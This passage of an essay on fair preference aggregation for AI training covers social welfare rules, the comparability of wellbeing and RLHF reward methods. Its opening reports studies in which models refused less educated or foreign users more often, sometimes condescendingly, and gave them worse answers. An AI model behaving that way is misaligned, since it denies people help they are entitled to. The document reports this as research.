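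In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both. The effects were weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's small declines were not significant.

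Claude refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Its language was condescending or mocking in 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users. The other two models refused these users no more often than anyone else. For highly educated users, country made little difference, except that Claude did worse for Iranians.

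Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested 2024 models and acknowledge that the biographies they generated may be caricatures. Real users also rarely begin by stating their schooling. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who state an identity with users who only sound like members of a group. Two open-weight models completed sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to a reference text. When the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, refusals fell almost to zero. The answers were also slightly closer to the reference than with standard English, although more negative in tone on sensitive topics. Some of the earlier penalty may therefore come from the biography itself. The experiment used only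 a sentence or two of synthetic dialect, so it gives little evidence about longer conversations.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They took real writing requests in Chinese, had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, depending on the aspect. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. If the relation is linear, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential aspect would be associated with about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

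The models mirrored users' weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is poor may therefore get a worse email. The evidence is limited because another model graded the answers, and its grades correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.55. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, although other aspects of fluency still helped. They also tested only the first reply, which a user can try to improve with more time and effort.

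Differences between languages support the same conclusion. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained mostly on English have higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese. It also reports far lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic than on questions about American culture. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) finds that models tend to imitate the writing of higher-status online communities better than that of lower-status ones.

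These studies all measure the quality of answers, which is only part of the benefit. A mediocre answer about a rash may do more for someone who can't afford a doctor than an excellent answer does for someone who is seeing one that afternoon. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Elle's audit, which found that reward models matched the opinions of low-income Americans relatively well. Language and education are sensible places to look for badly served users, but the developer has to test its own model and measure living standards separately.

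### What each rule has to compare

A developer who uses wellbeing levels needs numbers that mean the same thing for different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. With a level comparison, we can say that Ana is better off under one policy than Ben is under another. With a unit comparison, we can say that Ana's gain is, for example, twice Ben's loss. With a zero comparison, we can say whether Ana is above or below a fixed level of wellbeing, such as that of a life just worth living.

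One way to find out what a rule needs is to change the numbers and see whether its ranking of policies can change.

| Rule | What it must compare | Changes to the numbers that never affect its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Gains and losses | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive factor; adding a different constant for each person |
| Maximin rule | Levels | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone |
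| Priority rule with inequality aversion γ | Levels, gains and a fixed zero | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive factor |

The priority rule needs a non-arbitrary zero because its usual formulas depend on ratios between wellbeing levels, as Morreau and Weymark point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (2016). With γ = 1, a rise from 3 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 6 to 8, since both multiply the level by 4/3. Such ratios are meaningful for weights in kilograms but not for temperatures in Celsius, because the Celsius zero is set by convention.

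A different concave function, g(w) = −exp(−αw) with α positive, avoids this problem, because adding the same constant to everyone's level never changes the ranking. With α = 0.2, the company's rule selects R, and it still does if every level is 10 higher. But the ranking can now depend on the size of the unit. If the company halves all its numbers and leaves α at 0.2, the rule selects Q.

Few rules remain if the wellbeing scale has no fixed zero or unit. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if only levels and gains can be compared between people, any rule meeting certain standard conditions must be either leximin or, apart from ties, the sum rule. The conditions include treating people alike, disregarding people whom the choice does not affect, and not always siding with whoever will be best off whichever option is chosen. A developer who wants the priority rule, which lies between these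 two, therefore has to specify the zero or the unit of its scale.

### What comparisons can identify

Comparisons between answers provide much less than this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves every choice probability in the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged, and this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Each score therefore has meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a score of 5 for a medical answer and 2 for a recipe doesn't show that the user gained more from the medical answer.

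The units are just as uncertain, because the probability of a choice depends only on the product of a person's precision and the difference in utility between the options. If members of Group 1 choose P over Q 88 per cent of the time, P may be better for them by 0.2 with a precision of 10, or by 2 with a precision of 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point using temperature, the inverse of precision, because multiplying the temperature and all the reward weights by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

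The usual solution is to assume that everyone has the same precision, normally 1. This treats people who choose consistently as people with a lot at stake. But someone may choose consistently because they read the answers in their first language or had plenty of time. *logitr* (2022), a paper on software for fitting choice models, warns that estimates from different data sets are not directly comparable because the amount of noise may differ. Giving each person a separate precision helps only partly, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompts and much less reliable on others.

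A well-estimated difference may also not measure wellbeing. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences formed during the task, and some reflect none. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habit of choosing short answers or familiar formats can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even when it leads people to answers they would reject on reflection.

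### How the scale changes the winning policy

Comparisons don't determine the zero point on each group's wellbeing scale, so the developer has to choose it. One natural choice is to set zero at the group's wellbeing under the current model and measure gains relative to that. If the current model is P, the company gets this table.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
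| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −0.2 | +2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| R | −0.6 | 0 | +1 | −0.6 |
| S | −2 | −2 | +1.1 | −2 |

Maximin now chooses P, the worst of the four policies for Group 3, instead of S. If the company measured gains from Q, R or S, maximin would choose whichever of them was the baseline. Every group's gain under the baseline is zero, so when the baseline is the company's current policy, an alternative can beat it only by making every group better off.

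This mistake does not change the sum rule's choice, because subtracting a constant from each person's numbers lowers every policy's total equally. Unequal units can change it. Suppose the company fits a separate reward model to each group and assumes a precision of 1 throughout, while the true precision is 10 for Group 1 and 1 for the others. The fitted differences for Group 1 are then ten times too large. If Group 1's levels are scaled up by the same factor, the total is 4,370 for P and 4,276 for Q, so the sum rule chooses P. Any factor above about 2.2 leads to the same choice.

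Adding the same amount to every level can change which option the priority rule chooses. With γ = 1, the rule chooses R on the original numbers. After the company adds 10 to every level, Q scores 276.6 and R scores 275.9, so the rule chooses Q. Nobody's life has changed and every gap between groups is the same, but at P the weight on a member of Group 3 relative to one of Group 1 has fallen from 7/3 (about 2.3) to 17/13 (about 1.3). Adding just over 1.1 would have been enough to change the choice.

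### Asking people and using outside data

The most direct way to learn about people's wellbeing is to ask how well their lives are going, but a shared scale from 0 to 100 does not make their answers comparable. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that one person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. *PEBS* describes similar differences among people who rate model answers: some compress the scale, some stretch it, and some start from a higher baseline. A common remedy in other settings is to standardise each person's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Here, that would remove the information about who is worse off, because it gives everyone the same average.

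A questionnaire works better if it describes what particular points on the scale mean, for instance a life in constant pain or one with secure housing and good health, and respondents place themselves in relation to these anchors. Public measures such as quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which put death at 0 and full health at 1, can supply some of the anchors. Verbal grades alone are not enough because they give only an order. Morreau and Weymark point out that researchers often code self-reported health from "excellent" to "poor" as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, although 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would preserve the order equally well. Maximin gives the same ranking with either coding, but the sum rule may not.

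The anchors also have to stay the same over time. In an example from Morreau and Weymark, two people have wellbeing levels of 40 and 70 under one option and 50 and 50 under another. If everyone's wellbeing halves, the levels fall to 20 and 35 under the first option and 25 and 25 under the second. Halving the unit of measurement as well restores the original numbers, even though both people are worse off. A company that rewrites its survey between training runs can hide a real decline this way, or accidentally move a wellbeing floor.

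Someone still has to decide what the questions should cover. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships among the components of flourishing, and stresses that these components vary between cultures. Respondents may also understate their wellbeing if they learn that low answers get extra weight. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles misstated their circumstances to get a better score, and describes later audits as one way to encourage honest answers.

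Data on living conditions are harder to manipulate and don't depend on how someone uses a rating scale. Income, housing and health records can show that Group 3 is worse off than Group 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice suggests that comparing resources, or what people are able to do and be, may be less morally problematic than comparing satisfied preferences. Rawls applied his principle to "primary goods" instead of wellbeing. These measures are still proxies. Das cites concerns about the validity of one widely used vulnerability score for homeless people and proposes using administrative records to predict outcomes such as keeping a home. Such records also don't show how much a better answer would help.

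### Normalising the range and choosing a common unit

If a developer has data only on users' preferences, a common solution is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst available option to 0 and their best to 1. For the company, this gives the following scores, with the last column weighted by group size.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 65 |
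| Q | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 69.5 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 74.3 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

After normalisation, the sum rule selects R instead of Q. This favours the poor only by coincidence, because dividing by the range gives the most weight to the group with the least at stake, which here is Group 3. Its range is 1.1, compared with 2 for Group 1 and 4 for Group 2.

The normalised scores also depend on options that nobody intends to use. If the company drops S from the list, the ranges change and the totals become 60 for P, 56 for Q and 30 for R. The company would then choose P instead of R, even though S had the lowest total.

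Range normalisation is even less suitable for maximin. Under R, Group 2 has the lowest score, 0.5, even though it is the best-off group, because R gives it less than Q would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises the moral objection behind this result, which is that the method treats a modest person content with cheap food as no better or worse off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

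Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a more careful way to compare gains. They look for a common reference unit, meaning a change that one could add to any situation in larger or smaller amounts. The change works as a unit for a person if more of it is always better for them, and if adding the same amount to two situations never reverses which one they prefer. Their utility can then satisfy

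u(situation plus t units) = u(situation) + t

This fixes the person's utility except for an added constant. If the same unit works for everyone, their gains can be measured on one scale. Caradonna and Raines prove that if a planner relies only on such gains and meets standard conditions, such as treating people alike, the planner must use the sum rule. The constant can differ from person to person, so the method doesn't determine who is worse off and doesn't support maximin or the priority rule.

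A company could use waiting time in this way by offering some users a choice between a weaker answer now and a better one in a minute. A person's precision multiplies both the value they place on the better answer and their dislike of the wait, so it cancels when the company divides one by the other. Economists often do the same with prices. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that fixing the coefficient on cost at −1 turns the other coefficients into amounts of money. These amounts no longer depend on how noisy the choices are.

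A minute or a dollar may still be worth much more to one person than to another. If a user in Group 2 would pay $40 for a gain in wellbeing and a poorer user in Group 3 could pay only $5 for the same gain, the dollar scale counts the richer user's gain eight times as heavily. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that a shared unit measures what people feel. They also show that several units may be valid at once and lead to different rankings. For preferences over risky prospects, adding range-normalised utilities and multiplying utilities are both versions of the sum rule, with different units. In other populations no common unit exists, because people's preferences conflict so much that no change would please all of them.

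### Combining sources

How much of this the company needs depends on its rule. For maximin, records of living conditions may be enough to identify Group 3 as the worst off. If Group 3 remains the worst off under all four policies, as it does here, the company needs only that group's own ranking of the policies to choose S. Ordinary comparisons provide that ranking, so the company doesn't have to measure the size of any gain.

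Unlike the sum rule, the priority rule needs such records, and a developer who takes levels from a survey and gains from comparisons has to convert one into the other. Suppose the company's survey correctly puts the groups at 7, 8 and 3 under P, but its conversion doubles every gain and loss relative to P. Q is then the best policy under the priority rule with γ = 1, instead of R. The company can test for this before training by recalculating the best policy under a range of plausible scales. R remains the best of the four if every true level is 1 higher than recorded, or if every gain and loss is 1.8 times as large. If the measurements could be further off than that, the company does not yet know which policy is best under its rule.

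## Maximising the total

Under the sum rule, the company adds up what each user gains or loses and ignores how well off anyone was to begin with. If it moves from P to Q, the 60 members of Group 1 lose 0.2 points each, or 12 in all. The 10 members of Group 2 gain 2 each, or 20 in all, and the 30 members of Group 3 gain 0.2 each, or 6 in all. Q's total is therefore 14 points higher than P's, although the worst-off group barely benefits. R would give Group 3 another 24 points, but Groups 1 and 2 would lose a combined 44.

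Each person counts equally per unit of benefit, so a small group gains influence only where its members have a lot at stake.

| P against Q | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 60 for P | 10 for Q | 30 for Q |
| Points at stake | 12 for P | 20 for Q | 6 for Q |

In a vote, Group 2 would have 10 per cent of the votes. Under the sum rule, it accounts for 20 of the 38 points at stake, more than half, while Group 3's share falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent. In general, a group with 10 per cent of users outweighs everyone else under the sum rule only if each member has more than nine times as much at stake as each user outside the group. For a group with 30 per cent of users, the threshold is about 2.3 times.

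### The average reward as the target

Shirali and colleagues study a population of several user types, each with its own reward function, that must share one policy. They ask which ways of combining the types' rewards give the developer a well-defined target. Adding a constant to one type's rewards changes none of its choices, so many sets of rewards fit the same comparisons. A well-defined target must rank the answers the same way whichever set the developer picks. Under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards do this, which rules out taking the lowest reward or multiplying the rewards together.

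This result is about what comparisons can support and leaves open which distribution is fair. A developer who also has survey or income data on wellbeing levels can use other rules. The proof also allows any fixed weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal ones because they think unequal weights need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

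The average reward can rank answers differently from the Borda score, which pooled training follows. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet medium summaries win the Borda count, because they get just over 50 per cent of the labels against either alternative. The researchers also found that in 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, a different mix of options in the comparisons would change the Borda ranking but not the ranking by average reward.

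### What the developer must know about labellers

The average reward can't be calculated from anonymous labels, which is why the distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues apply. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the choice curve. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the gain from it, the average gain could be calculated from the share of labels. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at both ends, so very large stakes produce nearly the same labels as fairly large ones. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an answer and the other 30 per cent lose more. The answer gets about 51 per cent of the labels whether they each lose 10 or 1,000.

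Even two labels from the same person help. Let d be the average gap in reward between answers A and B, and V the variance of that gap across users. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

share choosing A ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ its second derivative. Standard training keeps only the first term, as if nobody disagreed. Paired labels supply V, because they can tell general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. A randomly drawn person who labels the same pair twice chooses A both times 25 per cent of the time in the first case and nearly 50 per cent in the second.

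The correction works when users disagree only mildly. For the company's choice between P and Q, the formula puts P's share of the labels at 47 per cent when η = 1, close to the true 48 per cent. When η = 10, it gives an impossible 220 per cent because users' stakes differ too much for the correction to work.

With labels from every type on every question, a developer can reach the exact target by keeping only the unanimous cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each labeller's odds of choosing A over B are exp(dᵢ), where dᵢ is that person's gap in reward. Independent odds multiply, so for a panel of m people

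Pr(all choose A) / Pr(all choose B) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)

Unanimous panels therefore reveal the sum of the gaps. The company could form panels of ten that mirror its users, with six people from Group 1, one from Group 2 and three from Group 3. At η = 1, unanimous panels would correctly favour Q, choosing it about four times as often as P. But only about one panel in 660 would be unanimous, and at η = 10 only about one in 500,000.

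Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on comparisons cannot avoid this waste. With more than three user types, any such method that is consistent (converges on the best policy as data accumulate) must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. To use those comparisons, the developer must give up either consistency or direct training.

The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, for three simulated types of user who preferred answers of different lengths. Compared with standard training, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and the policy's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The researchers redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so the experiment left out the method's main cost, which is paying real labellers for every discarded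 round.

### Averaging separate reward models

Shirali and colleagues' practical alternative is to model each type's rewards separately and then average them. For the company, this would involve five steps:

1. Record which group each labeller belongs to.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons.
3. Convert the three models' scores to a common unit, such as waiting time.
4. Average the scores for each answer, weighting them by the groups' shares of users: 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.
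5. Use the average to relabel the comparisons, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The third step stops a group with an inflated scale from dominating the average. The fourth changes the weight of minority feedback. Group 3 keeps its weight of 0.3 even if it supplies only 5 per cent of the labels, so each of its labels counts six times as much as in the pool.

A reward model fitted to few labels is less accurate than one fitted to many, and spending the labelling budget to maximise average accuracy may not fix this. Ding and colleagues prove that spending it this way can leave one group's preferences represented arbitrarily badly, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum requirement.

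### Measuring how much people have at stake

Repeating the same question is another way to find out how much someone cares. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each repeat is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry formula with a known precision. With a precision of 1, a user who picks P in three rounds out of four has an estimated gap of log(3/1), or 1.1. A user who picks P all four times has an infinite estimated gap, which makes the average unusable. One of the paper's methods replaces the logarithms with harmonic numbers (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on), which gives gaps of 0.83 and 2.08. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as rounds are added.

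The number of rounds per user provably needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility the developer wants to detect. No method can do better in the worst case. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make everyone look certain. Repeats are also scarce. LM Arena, a site where volunteers compare models, had fewer than three votes per user in its January 2024 data.

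In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to infer how strongly people prefer one option to another. They use a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger, so quick choices suggest a large difference. They prove that a suitably weighted average of choices recovers the population's average preference even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. On 13,793 choices between money now and more money later, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target reached 0.998, compared with about 0.993 for choices alone.

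That is a small gain on short, simple questions, and the method assumes that everyone applies the same threshold. With long answers, a user who reads slowly in a second language could also look nearly indifferent, and the method would then underweight some of the people the model already serves badly.

Asking people to score answers is simpler, but people who give more extreme scores get more influence over the total. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of annotators' scores at the extremes of 1 and 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Their average scores also ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, but that difference alone would not change how the sum rule ranks the options if everyone rated the same ones.

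### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the labels anonymous and assume that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so every user who likes an answer more than average has a counterpart who likes it less by the same amount. When two answers have equal average utility, these differences cancel and each answer gets half the labels. If one has a higher average, it gets more than half. The majority's choice on each pair therefore matches the ranking by average utility.

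The procedure changes only the loss function. Standard training penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it is. The sign estimator instead chooses scores that minimise the number of comparisons in which the rejected answer scores higher. Because this number changes in jumps, Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve and make the curve steeper as training proceeds. For utilities that are linear in an answer's features, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

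They tested the method on 43,834 pairs of assistant answers and 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the simulated preferences. Disagreement with the population's average preferences was under 8 per cent with the method, compared with roughly 13 per cent with standard training. The method also beat an algorithm that sorted users into two, three or five segments. It did so even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so it can tolerate some violations.

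The sign estimator is a poor fit for a minority with unusually high stakes, because no comparable group has equally high stakes on the other side. In Aouad and colleagues' example with a 70–30 split, the answer that badly harms the 30 per cent still gets most of the labels, so the sign estimator would choose it too. For the company, the method correctly ranks Q above P at η = 1 but reverses them at η = 10, because it favours whichever policy gets more labels.

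### The case for equal weights

The moral argument for the sum rule is that equal benefits deserve equal weight, whoever receives them. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests. On this view, a developer who discounts Group 2's gain because its members already live well treats their interests as less important. Equal weighting also implies that a pure transfer of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes the outcome neither better nor worse, whereas under the Pigou–Dalton axiom it is an improvement.

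In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for maximising the total. He assumed that each person evaluates risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same, and that a prospect is better for society whenever it is better for everyone in expectation (the ex ante Pareto principle). The social score must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if the utilities are comparable and society treats people alike.

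The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the ex ante Pareto principle in *Egalitarianism Is False*. If an 80 per cent chance of a reward is better for each person than a 20 per cent chance, the post argues, it seems odd to deny that the 80 per cent chance is better overall.

Another way to reach the sum rule is to scale utilities so that equal increases have equal social importance. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that this makes adding them up right by definition. If the numbers instead describe how well people's lives go, the sum rule still needs an argument that equal increases matter equally. The company's levels of 7, 8 and 3 describe people's lives in this way. To apply Harsanyi's theorem to them, the company must also assume that they match the utilities that explain people's choices under risk.

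### The separateness of persons

A person can sensibly accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid greater pain later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. The sum rule extends this reasoning across different people. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and the philosopher Robert Nozick added that the person who makes the sacrifice gets no greater good in return. When the company picks Q over R, each member of Group 3 gets 0.8 points less so that people who are already better off can have more.

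*Separateness of persons*, an online essay co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, gives the utilitarian replies. Anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts that some people may be made worse off to benefit others. The company cannot avoid this either, because each of its four policies leaves some group worse off than another policy would. A utilitarian can also value each person's wellbeing separately and regret Group 3's loss while accepting it.

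The harder version of the objection concerns adding up many small benefits. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rescuing Jones from an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football broadcast. Most people think Jones should be rescued however many viewers are watching. Parfit showed that a general refusal to add up small benefits can harm everyone. A community of just over a million people might have to choose, for each member in turn, between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Choosing the year every time would give each person one extra year, whereas choosing the minute every time would give each person two.

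An assistant answers so many requests that small benefits accumulate in this way. But Parfit's result depends on people taking turns. If a model holds back the same 30 people in every conversation, repetition does not compensate them, so the argument gives little support for choosing Q over R.

The dispute is not settled. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, argues that existing readings of the objection are often unclear or too easy on consequentialists. The objection also does not automatically favour the priority rule, which *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* criticises for failing in ways very similar to utilitarianism.

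### People who gain unusually much

Sen raises a related objection, that maximising total wellbeing can give less income to people who already get less wellbeing from it. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose the two share 100 units of income, and their wellbeing is √x and 2√x, where x is each person's income. The total is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80, which gives them wellbeing of about 4.5 and 17.9. An equal split would give them about 7.1 and 14.1.

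Sen argues that nothing guarantees disabled people gain more than others from extra income, and when they don't, the sum rule adds to their disadvantage. He does not claim that they always gain less. Accepting his objection requires only the view that a person's overall position should count for something alongside the size of the gain, not that the worse off should have absolute priority.

In the company's example, Group 2 is in the pleasure-wizard's position. Its members are already the best off, and each gains ten times as much from the move to Q as a member of Group 3. Better-off users could also gain more from a real assistant. Good tax advice is worth more to someone with savings, and a business plan is worth more to someone who can raise the money to carry it out. Zhou and colleagues' finding that fluent requests tend to get better answers suggests the same pattern. The sum rule also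 rewards people for exaggerating their stakes.

### When help does more for the worse off

Utilitarians reply that such cases are unusual, because help normally does more good for people who have less. Bentham's Bulldog notes that a few hundred dollars can double the yearly income of someone very poor but would make no difference to a billionaire. On this account, we have the intuition that the worse off deserve priority because we are used to goods such as money and food, which do less for us the more of them we have, and we wrongly apply the same pattern to wellbeing itself.

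Sen accepts that if everyone turned income into wellbeing in the same way, maximising the total would mean dividing a fixed sum equally. He calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality depends on people happening to be alike.

The reply applies to AI assistance only if worse-off users have fewer alternatives, as when someone cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. They must also be able to act on the AI's answer, which is harder without the time to attend a hearing or the money to pay a fee.

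The effort required also matters. A company can send money to a poor person directly, but it can improve a model's answers only through training, and the same effort may produce larger gains in English than in a language with little data. However, fixing frequent serious errors in a neglected language could do more good than slightly improving answers that are already excellent.

The reply does not hold in the company's case, because moving from Q to R gives 0.8 points to each member of Group 3, but that gain would have to exceed 1.47 points to outweigh the other two groups' losses. A company that suspects its figures understate the benefits to poorer users should measure those benefits before it releases Q.

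## Giving extra weight to the worse off

The sum rule ranks Q above R, but the priority rule can reverse that ranking by giving extra weight to Group 3's gains. The amount of extra weight depends on each group's wellbeing level and on the inequality aversion parameter γ, which the company has to choose.

### Parfit's two children

In Parfit's example, a parent must choose between living in the city and living in the suburb. The healthy child would gain 5 from the suburb, while the ill child, who is much worse off either way, would gain only 1 from the city. Many parents would still choose the city. An egalitarian can defend their choice by saying that inequality is bad in itself and that the gap between the children is smaller in the city (10) than in the suburb (16). Parfit proposed a different reason, which he called the Priority View: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these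 people are."

On the prioritarian view, the gap between users has no importance of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Parfit's comparison with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, helping a user at wellbeing level 3 has the same value whether the other users are at 7 or 3. The view also gives no reason to make better-off people worse off when nobody gains. Parfit thought an egalitarian had to welcome such a change in one respect, because it reduces inequality.

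The legal scholar Matthew Adler supports the view with an argument about claims. Each person has a claim to the outcome in which they would be better off, and the claim may be stronger if they would gain more or if they start from a lower level. Suppose Juan is worse off than Iris, and one option would give Iris one point of wellbeing while the other would give Juan one point. Their gains are equal, so if levels affect the strength of claims, Juan's claim is stronger. A utilitarian has to reply that levels make no difference to the strength of a claim.

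### Three axioms

Economists describe the rule more exactly with axioms. Any ranking must be some version of the priority rule if it depends only on people's wellbeing, treats people alike, counts a gain for one person as an improvement when nobody loses, and also satisfies the three axioms below.

Under the Pigou–Dalton axiom, a pure transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. An example is a transfer in which a member of Group 1 falls from 7 to 6 and a member of Group 3 rises from 3 to 4. The sum rule breaks this axiom because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

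Separability is the condition that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on how well off the people unaffected by the choice are. If wellbeing levels of 5, 5, 5 and 5 are better than 10, 3, 5 and 5, then 5, 5, 80 and 30 must be better than 10, 3, 80 and 30, because the last two people are unaffected in both comparisons. Parfit argued for a condition of this kind on the ground that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children today. If separability holds, the company can compare Q with R without finding out how well off everyone else in the world is.

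Leximin violates continuity, the condition that a small enough change in people's levels of wellbeing cannot overturn a strict preference. It ranks levels of 1, 9, 12 and 15 above levels of 1, 7, 50 and 100, because the worst off are tied and 9 exceeds 7. If everyone in the first distribution loses a millionth of a point, the ranking reverses, because the worst-off person there is now below 1.

Of the three, egalitarians dispute only separability. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. The inhabitants' wellbeing is the same in two versions of the case, but in the first they are much better off than people on other planets, and in the second they are much worse off. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second version. A prioritarian can answer that the help is worth the same in both, and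 that in the first version we also regret being unable to send the asteroid to somebody worse off. An egalitarian developer who finds this answer unconvincing has reason to prefer a rule that depends on relative position.

### Two formulas and a rank-based alternative

The power function used so far is called the Atkinson form. The other common version of the priority rule is the Kolm–Pollak form, the exponential function used earlier, with α = 0.2, to select R. Generalised Gini rules also favour the worse off, but they set each person's weight by rank. The table gives each rule's formula, the welfare weight found by differentiating it, and the changes of scale that do not change its ranking of policies.

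| Rule | Formula, summed over people | Welfare weight | Harmless changes of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w at γ = 1 | w^(−γ) | Multiplying every level by the same positive factor |
| Kolm–Pollak | −exp(−αw) | α exp(−αw) | Adding the same constant to every level |
| Generalised Gini | k × w, where k is larger for lower ranks | k | Both |

The Atkinson form needs a meaningful zero, as Adler and Treich (2015) also stress in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, and this matters most near the bottom of the scale. At γ = 1, a user at level 0.01 has a weight of 100, as much as 300 users at level 3 combined, and at level 0 the weight is infinite. An error in one survey answer could then dominate training, so a developer who uses this form should set a minimum level for its inputs. The Kolm–Pollak form does not have this problem. With α = 0.2, a user at level 0 has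 only 1.8 times the weight of a user at level 3.

A generalised Gini rule seems more convenient than either, since it needs no meaningful zero or fixed unit. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) applies such rules to recommender systems with up to 15,000 users and items. By choosing the rank weights, a developer can focus a system on, for example, its least satisfied 10 per cent of users. Because the rule sorts people by utility, the score has kinks where two people swap places, which make it hard to optimise. Do and Usunier smooth the score to address this.

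Weighting people's wellbeing by rank violates separability, because the better option can depend on the level of someone the choice doesn't affect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weights are 3 for the worst-off person, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. One option leaves Able at 50 and Baker at 100, and the other leaves them at 54 and 90. Rick is at the same level either way. If that level is 70, Able is the worst off and has three times Baker's weight, so Able's gain of 4 outweighs Baker's loss of 10. If Rick is at 10, Able has only twice Baker's weight, so Baker's loss outweighs Able's gain.

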